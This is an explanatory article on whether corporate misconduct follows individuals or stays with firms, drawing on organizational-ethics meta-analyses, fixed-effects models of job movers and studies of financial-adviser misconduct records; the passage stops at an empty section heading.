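# Bad apples or bad barrels: does corporate wrongdoing follow people or stay with companies?

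## What do "bad apples" and "bad barrels" claim, and how can data tell them apart?

"Bad apples" and "bad barrels" are two explanations of why companies break rules. The bad apple explanation is that wrongdoing comes from individuals' lasting traits, so it follows them when they change employer. The bad barrel explanation is that wrongdoing comes from an organization's culture, incentives and controls, so it continues when the organization replaces its people. Culture here means the shared values and norms from which members learn what conduct the organization expects. Misconduct means a breach of law, regulation or professional rules. It does not include a company's failure to keep a voluntary promise, which leaves a different kind of record.

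After a scandal, a board dismisses people if it blames bad apples and rewrites pay schemes and controls if it blames the barrel. To predict whether a bank will mis-sell again, or whether an AI developer still run by its founder will keep its safety promises, a forecaster has to decide whether to look at the company's record or the records of the people in it.

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when people change firms. If someone with a record of violations joins a new firm, the bad apple explanation predicts that violations there will rise, while the bad barrel explanation predicts no change. If a firm with a bad record replaces its leader with someone whose record is clean, the bad apple explanation predicts fewer violations, and the bad barrel explanation predicts about as many as before. Neither has to be wholly right, so the useful question is usually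 how much of the difference between firms follows people when they move and how much stays with the firm.

### Where the terms come from

In research, the pairing goes back to Treviño and Youngblood's *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels* (1990), an experiment that put both influences into one causal model. Participants did an in-basket exercise, playing a manager who works through letters and memos that call for decisions. The researchers measured two individual traits as the "apple" influences: each participant's stage of moral reasoning and locus of control, meaning how far they believe that results depend on their own actions. They tested the "barrel" influence by varying what participants learned about rewards and punishments for other people's conduct, and they included a control group.

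Moral reasoning affected decisions directly. Locus of control did too, and it also worked indirectly by changing what people expected to follow from their choices. Treviño and Youngblood found no direct effect of seeing others rewarded or punished, though seeing others rewarded had an indirect effect through the same expectations. These results seem to favor "bad apples" over "bad barrels", but the comparison was uneven because people develop their moral reasoning over a lifetime, while the exercise represented the company only through a set of papers. Years inside a real company might have a much larger effect.

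### Cases, larders and cellars

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a later meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), added causes that lie outside both the person and the firm. These "bad cases" are features of the decision itself, such as how much harm would follow and how close the victims are, which researchers call moral intensity. *Moral Intensity*, by Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), sorted 125 empirical papers by whether each feature influenced people's awareness of a moral issue, their judgment, their intention or their behaviour, and describes the results as equivocal. Cases still matter to anyone who follows people between firms, because an executive who leaves a retail bank for a software company faces different temptations, and the executive's violation count may change for that reason alone.

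The other addition is the society around the firm. Gonin, Palazzo and Hoffrage (2012) argue in *Neither Bad Apple nor Bad Barrel* that even good apples in good barrels may rot if the larder, meaning the wider society, is warm and damp. They criticize *Homo economicus*, the textbook picture of people as rational maximizers of their own interest. Early economists, they argue, assumed that custom and law would restrain such people, but three processes have since weakened that restraint. Specialization confines managers to narrow economic roles and keeps each of them from seeing what the whole enterprise does, so specialists with high personal standards can act immorally as a group. Individualization erodes shared norms, so staff look to their own firm's norms for guidance. Globalization lets companies move work to whichever country has the laxest rules.

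The larder argument is conceptual. Most of the evidence that Gonin and colleagues cite for the influence of economic theory comes from studies in which business students behaved more selfishly than other students. A larder that all firms share could explain why a whole industry gets worse at once, but not why one firm offends more than another.

*Bad Apples, Bad Barrels and Bad Cellars* (Muzio, Falconbridge and colleagues, 2016) defines the cellar more specifically, as the web of relations between professions, clients, employers and regulators. Its example is Parmalat, the Italian dairy group that collapsed in December 2003 with a hole of 14 billion euros in its accounts. Parmalat had falsified its accounts in each of its 13 years as a listed company. A few days before investigators detected the fraud, 57 of 66 analysts' reports still recommended buying or holding the shares. Part of the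 explanation is that each profession relied on another's work. Deloitte, which audited the group accounts, relied on Grant Thornton's audits of several subsidiaries, including the one where Parmalat hid its worst items. Rating agencies relied on the auditors, and analysts relied on both.

Muzio's *From Guardianship to Complicity* (2025), a more recent statement of the argument, traces such failures to boundaries between professions and their surroundings that are too weak, too strong or too uncertain. His example of a boundary that is too weak is Enron, the American energy trader that went bankrupt in 2001. Accounting firms sold audits cheaply to win better-paid consulting work from the same client, and an auditor who hopes for a consulting contract has little reason to ask awkward questions. This explanation requires neither a rogue accountant nor a rogue firm, since any large accounting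 firm with the same mix of business would have the same incentive.

### Ordinary wrongdoers

Donald Palmer, a professor of organizational behaviour at the University of California, Davis, argues in *Normal Organizational Wrongdoing* (2012) that ordinary people commit most organizational wrongdoing. He contrasts this with the conventional picture of the wrongdoer as "extraordinary in a malevolent way", a phrase of his that Misangyi (2014) quotes in a review of the book. Palmer concludes that even the most ethical and law-abiding people run a significant risk of entanglement in wrongdoing once they work in an organization, according to an extract from Karl Weick's *Administrative Science Quarterly* review in Social Science Space's *Karl Weick on Organizational Wrongdoing* (2013).

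Palmer's *Why is wrongdoing in and by organizations so common?* uses the Ford Pinto as one illustration. In its account, Ford's Lee Iacocca told the designers of this small car in the 1970s that it must weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than 2,000 dollars to make. Tests before production showed that the car tended to catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind at fairly low speed. A rubber bladder in the fuel tank would have helped, at about 11 dollars a car, but the engineers left out such safety measures because they threatened the cost limit. Nobody had to be callous for this to happen, because the engineers were following a rule that made commercial sense. Palmer's colleague Michael Maher, in UC Davis' *Organizational Crime*, describes most of the cases in their database of corporate crime as "ordinary people doing ordinary things".

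Palmer's main evidence is that wrongdoing is common. He cites Ronald Clement's finding that 40% of the firms on the 1999 Fortune 100 list had committed misconduct serious enough for the national media to report between 2000 and 2005. Palmer reasons that this figure would be much lower if wrongdoers were outliers. The size of these companies weakens this inference, because a firm with 100,000 employees needs very few rogues to reach the newspapers once in several years. Interviews with offenders also support Palmer's view. In Warwick Business School's *Rotten to the core*, Graeme Currie reports that he and his colleagues interviewed 70 white-collar inmates of an American prison, and that most had not stood to gain personally but had acted out of fear of failure or a wish to help a client. However, these are offenders' own accounts, with no comparison group of colleagues who stayed honest under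 the same pressures.

Palmer's view doesn't fit neatly under bad barrels, because he also objects to explanations that blame a perverse culture or a misaligned bonus scheme, which treat the guilty firm as abnormal. He stresses hierarchy, standard procedures, the division of labour and the influence of colleagues, which no organization can do without. If he is right, people and firms may differ little in their underlying tendency to offend, and chance would explain much of who gets caught in a given year. Misangyi mainly criticizes Palmer's book for leaving out the larger institutions outside the firm, which are the starting point for the larder and cellar arguments.

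### Movers and fixed effects

Researchers cannot separate the two explanations using one leader's record at one firm, because the leader and the firm are the same in every year. They can do so with movers, people they observe at two or more employers, because the person stays the same while the firm changes.

Suppose firm X has 10 violations a year and firm Y has 2. X's leader then replaces Y's leader, and violations at Y rise to 5 a year. If leaders accounted for the whole difference of 8, Y would have risen to 10, and if firms accounted for all of it, Y would have stayed at 2. On the simplest reading, the rise of 3 is the difference between the two leaders, because the firm is the same before and after. The remaining 5 is the difference between the two firms, because the same leader had 10 violations a year at X and has 5 at Y.

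Economists do the same with thousands of people at once. The standard model, which Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis devised in 1999 for the study of wages, appears in *TWICE* (2026), a paper on wage inference, as

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \psi_{j(i,t)} + X'_{it}\beta + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome for person $i$ in year $t$, which was the logarithm of the wage in the original and is violations in the present case. The person's fixed effect, $\alpha_i$, is the constant part of the outcome that the model assigns to that person at every firm. The term $\psi_{j(i,t)}$ is the fixed effect of the firm that employs the person that year. $X_{it}$ holds measured influences such as age and the calendar year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever remains. Researchers can use these estimates to calculate what share of the variation is associated with persons and what share with firms. *Managing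 with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked senior managers from firm to firm and found that manager fixed effects explain a significant part of the differences in firms' investment, financial and organizational practices. Those are business policies, and whether misconduct follows the same pattern has to be tested separately.

The method estimates only differences between leaders and differences between firms. In the example, adding a point to both leaders and subtracting one from both firms would fit every figure equally well. The method can compare two groups of firms only if a chain of movers links them. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) warns that having only a handful of movers makes the estimated firm effects noisy, and that this noise biases any shares of variation calculated from them. Violations are also rare, which adds more noise. If they occur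 independently at a steady rate of 2 a year, about one year in twenty will have 5 or more, so chance alone could explain firm Y's rise.

A fixed effect also doesn't show how a person came to be prone to wrongdoing. Palmer argues, in Misangyi's summary, that gaining and holding power can dull a person's sense of what counts as wrong. If firm X changed a manager in this way, the manager would bring the habit to firm Y, and the model would attribute it to the person even though firm X produced it. This matters a lot when deciding whom to blame, though hardly at all when forecasting.

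### What spoils the test

The 3-to-5 split assumes that the influences of leader and firm simply add up. Moving Y's old leader to X would test this, because violations at X should then fall by the same 3 points, from 10 to 7. Suppose they fall to 4 instead, because X has weak controls and a reckless leader can do more damage there. The gap between the leaders is then 3 points at Y and 6 at X, so the original 8 points divide into 3 for leaders and 5 for firms if we compare the leaders at Y, or 6 and 2 if we compare them at X. Neither split is the true one. A match effect is the part of an outcome that is specific to one person at one firm, and misconduct seems likely to involve such effects, since the metaphor itself implies that barrels affect apples. Ashkanasy, Windsor and Treviño (2006) studied this possibility in *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels Revisited*, testing whether people's moral reasoning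 and their belief in a just world interact with the rewards and punishments they expect from their organization.

A second assumption is that moves are unrelated to other changes in the outcome. This is seldom true, because people choose firms and boards choose leaders. Y's board, for example, may have already decided on an aggressive sales drive and then looked for someone to run it. If violations would have reached 4 under any leader, the new one accounts for 1 of the 3 extra points and the board for the rest. Departures aren't random either. *Organizational Wrongdoing as the “Foundational” Grand Challenge*, the editors' introduction to a two-volume collection, describes a study by Pozner, Mohliver and Moore of American firms that had to correct their published earnings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the accounting reform of 2002. Firms temporarily exempt from one of the act's key provisions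 were 45% more likely to replace their chief executive afterwards, while firms that had to meet every provision were 26% less likely to do so. Whether a firm replaces its leader after misconduct thus depends partly on the rules in force. Boards also tend to replace leaders after an unusually bad year, which is likely to be followed by a better one whoever takes over.

Changes of strategy are harder to deal with because they often happen in the same month as the change of leader. Their consequences should be attributed to the leader if the leader brought the strategy, but to the firm if the owners imposed it and hired a leader to carry it out. The data cannot separate these cases when both changes have the same date. Controlling for the firm's growth or debt does not solve this, because it also removes any effect the leader had through growth or debt. Deaths in office help a little because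 the board does not choose their timing, but it still chooses the successor.

Recorded violations can also rise because detection improves, since counts include only the violations that somebody found. Suppose firm Y commits 10 violations a year and the regulator detects a fifth of them. If the new leader's reputation attracts enough scrutiny to raise that share to a half, recorded violations go from 2 to 5, as in the example, although nobody at Y has behaved any differently. *Organizational Wrongdoing as the "Foundational" Grand Challenge* calls unreported wrongdoing difficult, if not impossible, to observe, and therefore leaves open whether the growing number of reported cases reflects more wrongdoing or more attention. Palmer's definition makes wrongdoing itself depend on enforcers, because it covers whatever "social control agents", such as regulators, label as wrongful. These agents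 can change what counts as wrongful, as the United States did in 1950 when the Celler-Kefauver Act outlawed acquisitions that had been common practice, and they may hesitate to take on opponents with greater resources.

The resulting error can favour either explanation. Misconduct will look more personal than it is if regulators track known offenders from job to job, and more like a property of the firm than it is if they supervise some firms more closely than others year after year. Where the gatekeepers fail altogether, the misconduct goes unrecorded. A researcher who compiled known accounting violations in 2002 would have had no reason to list Parmalat, which was then in its thirteenth year of false accounts.

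## What do meta-analyses of unethical behaviour at work show?

Researchers who study unethical behaviour at work usually question people once, at work or in a classroom, and check whether those with a certain trait, or those who describe their firm in a certain way, also make more unethical choices. A meta-analysis pools many such studies and normally gives the larger ones more weight. The pooled results lend some support to both the bad-apple and the bad-barrel explanations. They are much weaker evidence on whether wrongdoing moves with people or stays with firms, because most of the research does not track what happens after someone leaves one employer for another.

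### The 2010 figures

In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined more than 30 years of research, with 136 samples and 43,914 people, some of them employees and some university students. They studied unethical choice, which includes both intention (what people say they would do, often in response to a short invented story, or vignette) and behaviour (what they did, or report having done). *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (2019), an evidence review by Barends, Capezio and colleagues for the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, defines unethical behaviour as action by a member of an organization that violates widely accepted moral norms. This definition is broader than misconduct, because many actions that people consider immoral break no law or professional rule.

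The table gives the main correlations as Barends and colleagues list them, without their signs. The last column squares each one.

| Factor | Group | Unethical choices | Size of corrected correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced moral reasoning | Apple | Fewer | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| Machiavellianism | Apple | More | 0.27 | 7.3% |
| External locus of control | Apple | More | 0.13 | 1.7% |
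| Agreement that the act is wrong | Case | Fewer | 0.34 | 11.6% |
| Egoistic climate | Barrel | More | 0.14 | 2.0% |
| Benevolent climate | Barrel | Fewer | 0.29 | 8.4% |
| Principled climate | Barrel | Fewer | 0.31 | 9.6% |
| Having a code of conduct | Barrel | Little difference | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Enforcing the code | Barrel | Fewer | 0.41 | 16.8% |

Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of other people with a readiness to manipulate them. People with an external locus of control attribute events to outside forces. An ethical climate is what staff believe their organization expects of them, which may be to look after themselves (egoistic), care about others (benevolent) or follow rules (principled). The meta-analysis also found more unethical choices among relativists, who think that right and wrong depend on the circumstances, and fewer among idealists, who hold to universal principles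 and a concern for others. Age and gender mattered little after accounting for the other factors.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things have no linear relation. Questionnaires measure traits with random error, which pulls a correlation towards zero. A corrected correlation, $\rho$, is an estimate of what error-free measures would have given. It divides the observed correlation $r$ by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

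$$\rho = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

If a Machiavellianism scale has a reliability of 0.8, a measure of unethical choice has a reliability of 0.7, and the observed correlation between them is 0.20, the corrected correlation is 0.20 divided by 0.75 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.7), or 0.27. The correction accounts only for random error. If respondents make themselves look better on both questionnaires, the correction also enlarges the resulting bias.

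Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, so Machiavellianism accounts for about 7% of the variation in unethical choice. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people in the more Machiavellian half would also fall in the more unethical half, compared with 41 in the less Machiavellian half. That difference could be useful to a firm that hires thousands of people a year, but it is a poor basis for predicting what one person will do.

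### When the factors compete

Enforcing a code explains more than twice as much as any of the three traits in the table, which seems to favour the bad-barrels view. But the rows overlap, so adding them up would not give a fair comparison between people and companies. For example, a firm that enforces its code probably also has a principled climate, so the figure for each includes some of the influence of the other.

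Kish-Gephart and colleagues dealt with the overlap by structural equation modelling, which fits a set of linked regressions and estimates each factor's relation to the outcome while it holds the others constant. A factor can look important alone and contribute nothing in such a model. Imagine that culture correlates 0.30 with ethical choices, that climate correlates 0.40 with them, and that culture and climate correlate 0.75 with each other. With climate held constant, the coefficient for culture is

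$$\beta = \frac{0.30 - 0.75 \times 0.40}{1 - 0.75^2} = 0$$

In this research, ethical culture means the formal and informal systems, such as rewards and leaders' example, that steer staff towards or away from ethical conduct. *The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, an earlier conference version from the same university, includes strong ethical cultures in its list of influences. Barends and colleagues report that in the 2010 article, culture explained nothing beyond what climate and code enforcement already explained. Culture may still be important, because climate and enforcement may be the parts of it that questionnaires measure best.

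No single group of causes in the model accounted for the effects of the others, and the article concludes that unethical choice has many determinants. It also calls for more research that examines different sets of causes together. When few studies measure personality and climate in the same people, a pooled model has to take its correlations from different groups of studies, so its comparison of personality with climate rests partly on different people answering different questions.

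The ranking also depends on which traits and outcomes researchers choose. O'Boyle's 2012 meta-analysis of 245 samples, which Barends and colleagues summarize, covered counterproductive work behaviour, meaning acts against an organization's norms and interests, such as theft, sabotage and unexplained absence. Its correlation with narcissism was 0.43, slightly above the figure for enforcing a code, while the correlations with Machiavellianism and psychopathy were 0.25 and only 0.07. An older synthesis, Martin and Cullen (2006), pooled 44 samples and found that dysfunctional behaviour had correlations of −0.14 with caring climates and −0.17 with climates that stress rules, roughly half of the 2010 values for benevolent and principled climates. Comparing O'Boyle's narcissism figure with these climate figures would suggest that traits matter far more, whereas the 2010 table suggests the reverse.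 The meta-analyses therefore support the answer "both" only in the sense that neither explanation can be dropped. They don't show how much is due to people and how much to firms, which studies of movers can estimate.

Kish-Gephart and colleagues were surprised that several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intention, even though an intention is easier to report and faces fewer obstacles. They take this as a sign that some unethical acts come from an "ethical impulse" and involve little weighing of costs and benefits. If so, vignettes, which give respondents time to reflect, may understate some of the influences on behaviour in a real office.

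### What experiments add

A correlation cannot show whether a bad climate makes people behave badly or people who behave badly describe their climate as bad. Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers assign participants to treatments at random. Bellé and Cantarelli (2017) pooled 137 experiments from 73 publications. They report effects as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

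Monitoring had the largest effect of those that Barends and colleagues quantify. Over 19 experiments with 2,575 participants, it reduced unethical behaviour by 0.84 standard deviations ($g$ = −0.84), so the average monitored participant behaved better than about 80% of unmonitored ones, if scores follow a bell curve. Social influences, such as seeing other people cheat, raised unethical behaviour by 0.48 standard deviations over 33 experiments. Moral reminders, such as showing participants a code of ethics, lowered it by 0.43 over 15 experiments.

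These experiments are good evidence that situations cause unethical behaviour, but they don't help us judge whether situations matter more than character, because experimenters can't assign personalities the way they assign people to be monitored by a camera. Experimenters also choose how strong the treatment is, and two real companies may differ much less in how closely they watch their staff than the "monitored" and "unmonitored" groups in a laboratory do. In addition, 77% of the experiments used students, who had no career or colleagues at stake in the task.

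Barends and colleagues also describe two randomized trials in which sanctions worked less well when leaders justified them as a deterrent, apparently because people felt distrusted. Firms that enforce their codes may have better-behaved staff because enforcement convinces people that the rules are serious, and fear of punishment may matter less than one would guess.

The CIPD review sorts all such findings under apples, barrels and cases, but these categories do not separate what follows a person to a new job from what stays with the company. For example, it lists under bad apples the finding that greedy and egocentric individuals are more likely to behave unethically. The evidence comes from Bellé and Cantarelli's experiments, which induced greed by getting participants to think about money, surrounding them with wealth or offering them payment, and induced egocentrism by putting them into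 competition or a conflict of interest. The participants who received these treatments were no greedier by nature than the rest. If a bonus scheme has the same effect on traders, it will also affect their replacements, as the bad barrel explanation predicts.

The CIPD review also counts happiness, fear and frustration as apples, though these are passing states, and the availability of excuses, though a workplace can supply those. The 2010 meta-analysis treats agreement among peers that an act is wrong as a feature of the case, while the CIPD review treats it as part of the barrel. Personality traits and moral reasoning are more likely to stay with people when they change jobs, and their correlations with unethical behaviour range from very small to moderate.

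Some of the evidence involves both the person and the company. Barends and colleagues report that abusive supervision, such as ridiculing subordinates in front of others, raises unethical behaviour particularly among employees with Machiavellian traits. A firm with abusive managers but no Machiavellian employees, or Machiavellian employees but no abusive managers, would have less unethical behaviour than the separate correlations suggest. An additive model of persons and firms misses this kind of match effect.

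### Leaders belong to both explanations

Research on leadership generally appears under organizational causes, since a boss is part of the barrel from an employee's point of view. But a boss is also a person who can leave the company. Even if bad leadership correlates with bad conduct by staff, the wrongdoing could still end, or move elsewhere, when the leader leaves.

Harun and Taib (2026) pooled studies of the relationship between unethical leadership and unethical pro-organizational behaviour, meaning acts that violate the law or society's moral standards to benefit the organization, such as accounting fraud, price-fixing and keeping information from the public. This outcome is much closer to corporate misconduct than theft from an employer is. Earlier meta-analyses had covered unethical behaviour at work more broadly without isolating this relationship. Harun and Taib found that staff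 under unethical leaders do more of these things, and that the effect is moderate. Results varied between studies by more than chance would produce. One test suggested publication bias, but a second method showed too few signs of missing studies to justify adjusting the estimate.

Leaders may also shape the climate that other studies treat as the firm's own. In Clarke's 2013 meta-analysis of 35 studies of safety at work, workers complied better with safety rules when leaders actively managed them through rules and rewards (a correlation of 0.41) or inspired them (0.31). Leadership affected compliance partly through the safety climate that workers perceived. A good safety climate may therefore depend on a particular manager, and researchers who survey workers while that manager is still in post will record it as a property of the workplace.

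Evidence on the character of leaders is thinner. Barends and colleagues write that dark traits are more strongly linked to counterproductive behaviour among people in authority, and conclude that narcissistic and Machiavellian leaders are a particular risk. They base this on O'Boyle's meta-analysis, and add in their summary of it that the effect of psychopathy and narcissism may also change in cultures that emphasize duty and loyalty. But these findings concern acts that harm the employer. A trait that predicts whether a manager steals from the firm may not predict whether a chief executive approves false accounts to keep the share price up.

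### From questionnaires to corporate misconduct

The pooled samples consist mostly of employees and students, and the outcomes are often minor. Barends and colleagues excluded research on criminal behaviour, corruption, bullying and sexual misconduct, so their conclusions don't cover much of the conduct that companies are taken to court for. They also selected studies with medium or large effects. Their review therefore cannot show how many plausible causes have little influence, and its finding that there is "not one main factor" partly reflects which studies it included.

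One of these meta-analyses shows publication bias. Bedi and Schat (2013) pooled 118 samples on organizational politics, the extent to which employees see colleagues as serving themselves at others' expense. Its correlation with counterproductive behaviour was 0.50 in published studies and 0.32 in unpublished ones, which is 25% and 10% of the variance respectively. That gap is larger than most of the differences between individual and organizational factors in the 2010 table.

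A more basic difficulty is that the same person often answers both questionnaires. In a 2015 meta-analysis by Bedi and colleagues, with 54,920 employees, followers' ratings of how ethical their leader was correlated 0.61 with ethical behaviour, 0.56 with job satisfaction and 0.53 with self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what one sets out to do. Ethical leaders may produce all of this, but contented employees who answer every question favourably would produce much the same pattern, and employees who cut corners have a motive to describe their boss as worse.

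*Under Pressure* avoids this problem by taking culture and misconduct from separate sources. For 925 listed American firms, it measures culture by computer analysis of employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor, and misconduct by violations of laws and regulations. Firms whose reviews described pressure to perform paid more in fines, and the link was stronger in decentralized firms. Fines bear directly on the question of corporate wrongdoing, though they also depend on how hard regulators look. The result doesn't show who brought the pressure, since a chief executive who sets punishing targets would affect both the reviews and the fines.

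Moving from individuals to firms can also reverse the relative importance of the two explanations. O’Boyle, Forsyth and O’Boyle (2010), in *Bad Apples or Bad Barrels*, propose a model of counterproductive behaviour that separates individual, group and organizational causes, and some arithmetic shows why the levels need separating. Suppose a lasting trait and a shared climate each explain 7% of the differences between individuals, and everything else is individual chance. In firms of 1,000 people whom nobody has selected for the trait, the ruthless and the scrupulous roughly cancel out, but the climate affects everyone in the firm. The variance between firms' averages is then

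$$0.07 + \frac{0.93}{1000} \approx 0.071$$

and climate accounts for nearly 99% of it. On these assumptions, two influences that look equal in a survey of employees are wildly unequal in a comparison of companies.

The assumptions favour the barrel explanation, however, because firms attract and select particular kinds of people, and some staff have more influence than others. A chief executive's character does not average out against those of 999 subordinates if the chief executive sets their targets. The calculation does show that we can infer little about how much a leader's personality matters to the company from a small correlation between personality and unethical behaviour among ordinary employees.

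### Why a bad climate need not outlast its people

The correlations with climate may reflect differences among employees of the same company, although of all these results they look most like support for the bad barrel explanation. Perceived climate is an opinion, and colleagues can disagree about it. In a survey of a single company, the company can't explain differences between respondents because it is the same for all of them. Perceived climate may still correlate with conduct there, because people with different temperaments, teams or bosses see the company differently.

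Averaging the answers within each firm removes this problem but leaves a worse one. Suppose firms A and B each have 100 employees, of whom 40 at A and 10 at B are ruthless, and each ruthless person commits one breach a year wherever they work. Staff at A see far more corner-cutting, so they describe a more egoistic climate than staff at B do. Climate and breaches then correlate perfectly, even though neither firm has any influence on how its staff behave.

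Suppose instead that the two workforces are alike, but A has a sales scheme that pushes 40 of any 100 people into a breach, while B's pushes only 10. A survey would find the same climate scores and number of breaches as before. The results would differ only if the firms exchanged workforces. In the first case, the 40 breaches would move to B, and B's climate would soon become egoistic. In the second, A would still have 40 breaches a year, committed by people who had behaved better at B.

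## Does misconduct follow financial advisers from firm to firm?

Researchers can't make two companies swap workforces, but job moves in the American securities industry come fairly close to such a swap. Between a sixth and a fifth of its advisers leave their firm each year. Anyone who sells securities to the public must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's public online database, BrokerCheck, lists each person's employers, customer disputes and disciplinary history. Researchers can therefore link an offence to a named person at a named firm in a given year, then follow that person to the next firm.

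The register probably also misses less than court records do. In a doctoral thesis on the industry, *Empirical Investigation of the Causes and Effects of Misconduct*, Assadi (2018) notes that since 1989 standard contracts have sent customers' disputes to binding arbitration, which costs less than a lawsuit. Customers are therefore likely to pursue complaints they would drop elsewhere. Typical complaints concern unsuitable investments, trades the customer never approved, and "churning", which means trading on a customer's account only to earn commission.

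### Repeat offenders

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, followed all 1.2 million people who were on the register at some time between 2005 and 2015. They call everyone on it a financial adviser, including people who only carry out trades. They counted six of FINRA's 23 kinds of record entry as misconduct, including settled customer disputes, arbitration awards to customers and final regulatory penalties. By this definition, 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and about 0.6% had a new offence recorded in any one year. These were seldom clerical errors, since the median settlement was 40,000 dollars.

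The offences cluster in a small group of people. Of the registered advisers with a record, 27% had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues compare this with what bad luck would produce. They could observe offenders for 3.6 further years on average, and if everyone ran the same yearly risk of 0.6%, the share who offended again would be

$$1-(1-0.006)^{3.6} \approx 2.1\%$$

The comparison is a little uneven because the 27% covers whole careers, but even after thirty more years at that risk, only 17% of offenders would have committed a second offence. Malpractice claims against American doctors are about as frequent in any one year, but more than half of all doctors eventually face one, which suggests that luck plays a much larger part in those claims.

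Offences could also cluster because some firms push their staff into offending year after year. To rule this out, Egan and colleagues compared each adviser with others at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Advisers with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to offend again than their coworkers were to offend. Added to the base rate of 0.6%, this makes them five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. A bad climate that affects the whole office cannot explain this difference between people who work there. The absolute risk is still small, at about 3% a year.

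This result alone doesn't show that misconduct moves with people. It pools advisers who changed firms with those who stayed, and an adviser who stays keeps the same clients, the same products and perhaps the same sales targets. A single long dispute can also be recorded in two calendar years. The timing of new offences partly answers both objections. The yearly risk falls from 11% one year after an offence to about 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine. That last figure is still two and a half times the average, although many offenders will have changed employer by then. But the risk would stay steady if misconduct came only from a fixed trait, so the steep fall suggests either that circumstances also matter or that the worst offenders leave the industry first.

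Many offenders move to another firm. In the year after an offence, 48% leave their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. Some of this gap is due to the definition of misconduct, because one of its six kinds is leaving a job after allegations. Of the offenders who leave, 44% find another job in the industry within a year, not much below the 52% for leavers without a recent offence. Overall, 52% of offenders stay at their firm, 21% move to another and 27% leave the industry. Advisers whose offences led to larger payments are more likely to lose their jobs and less likely to find new ones.

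### Bad firms, or firms where offenders gather?

Firms also differ a great deal in how many of their advisers have misconduct records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) report that the share exceeds 15% at some of the largest firms, and that some firms have clean records while others offend persistently. According to the working paper version, almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record in 2015, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. If the share of a firm's advisers who commit new offences is one percentage point higher this year, it tends to be a third of a point higher next year.

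Bad apples could also explain this, because an adviser's record moves with the adviser. A firm that hires ten past offenders adds ten to its count, even though they committed the offences elsewhere. Egan and colleagues find that such sorting is common. Advisers who change firms after an offence tend to join firms that already employ more offenders, and those firms are also less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. The researchers' explanation is that customers differ in how well they understand finance. Some firms can rely on customers who never look at BrokerCheck, while others attract careful customers by avoiding misconduct. In support of this, the researchers also find more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary retail investors.

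Honest advisers add to the sorting by leaving firms where misconduct occurs. Gelman and Shoham, in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions* (2026), studied more than 11 million adviser-years between 2004 and 2019. They call an adviser honest if the register shows no past offence. After misconduct at their firm, 17.8% of honest advisers leave within the year, compared with 15.3% when there has been none. The rate hardly changes for advisers with records. The honest advisers who leave go to firms with less misconduct. Gelman and Shoham attribute this to advisers' fear for their reputations, which fits the finding that honest advisers react more strongly when the offence happened nearby, when the press covered it, and when their own clients are financially sophisticated.

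Because of this sorting, a firm can have a bad record for years without corrupting anybody, as long as it keeps hiring offenders and losing honest staff. Its tolerance of misconduct is still a property of the firm and would presumably outlast any particular adviser. Offenders may also change the firms they join. Dimmock and colleagues, cited by Egan and colleagues, found that fraud spreads from firm to firm through the networks people form over their careers. If so, some of what looks like a firm's bad culture came from new recruits.

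### Assadi's decomposition

Assadi tried to measure how much of the misconduct goes with brokers and how much with firms. He applied the mover model described earlier, in which every person and every firm has its own constant, to two random samples of brokers' careers from 1974 to 2013. The simple sample covers 4,810 brokers, drawn from everyone FINRA had ever registered, and 1,996 firms. For the other sample, he chose 4,854 brokers who were active in May 2013, using a method that makes them more likely to share employers. Their moves link nearly all of the 1,613 firms they had worked at into one network, which makes the firms easier to compare. But this sample leaves out brokers who had already been forced out of the industry for misconduct.

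The variance of a sum equals the sum of the covariances between each of its parts and the whole. Each part's share of the variation in misconduct is therefore its covariance with misconduct, divided by the variance of misconduct:

$$\text{persons' share} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\alpha_i,\; y_{it})}{\operatorname{Var}(y_{it})} \qquad \text{firms' share} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\psi_{j(i,t)},\; y_{it})}{\operatorname{Var}(y_{it})}$$

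The symbols mean the same as in the mover model, hats mark estimates, and $y_{it}$ is the number of offences by broker $i$ in year $t$. Assadi then added a constant for each broker-firm pair to capture match effects. He also counted misconduct in three ways: arbitration awards against the broker, awards plus settlements, and awards, settlements and regulatory penalties together.

The table gives his results. The two rows on random offences are not his, and the text below explains them.

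| Sample | Measure of misconduct | Brokers | Firms | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Awards | 9.4% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| Simple | Awards and settlements | 11.5% | 5.9% | 20.4% |
| Simple | All, with penalties | 12.9% | 6.5% | 18.2% |
| *Simple* | *Random offences* | *9.0%* | *3.5%* | *8.2%* |
| Better connected | Awards | 5.5% | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| Better connected | Awards and settlements | 8.9% | 1.9% | 16.6% |
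| Better connected | All, with penalties | 8.9% | 2.2% | 15.2% |
| *Better connected* | *Random offences* | *7.7%* | *2.5%* | *8.0%* |

Assadi concludes that lasting differences between individual financial advisers explain two to five times as much of the variation in misconduct as lasting differences between firms.

### How far the ratio can be trusted

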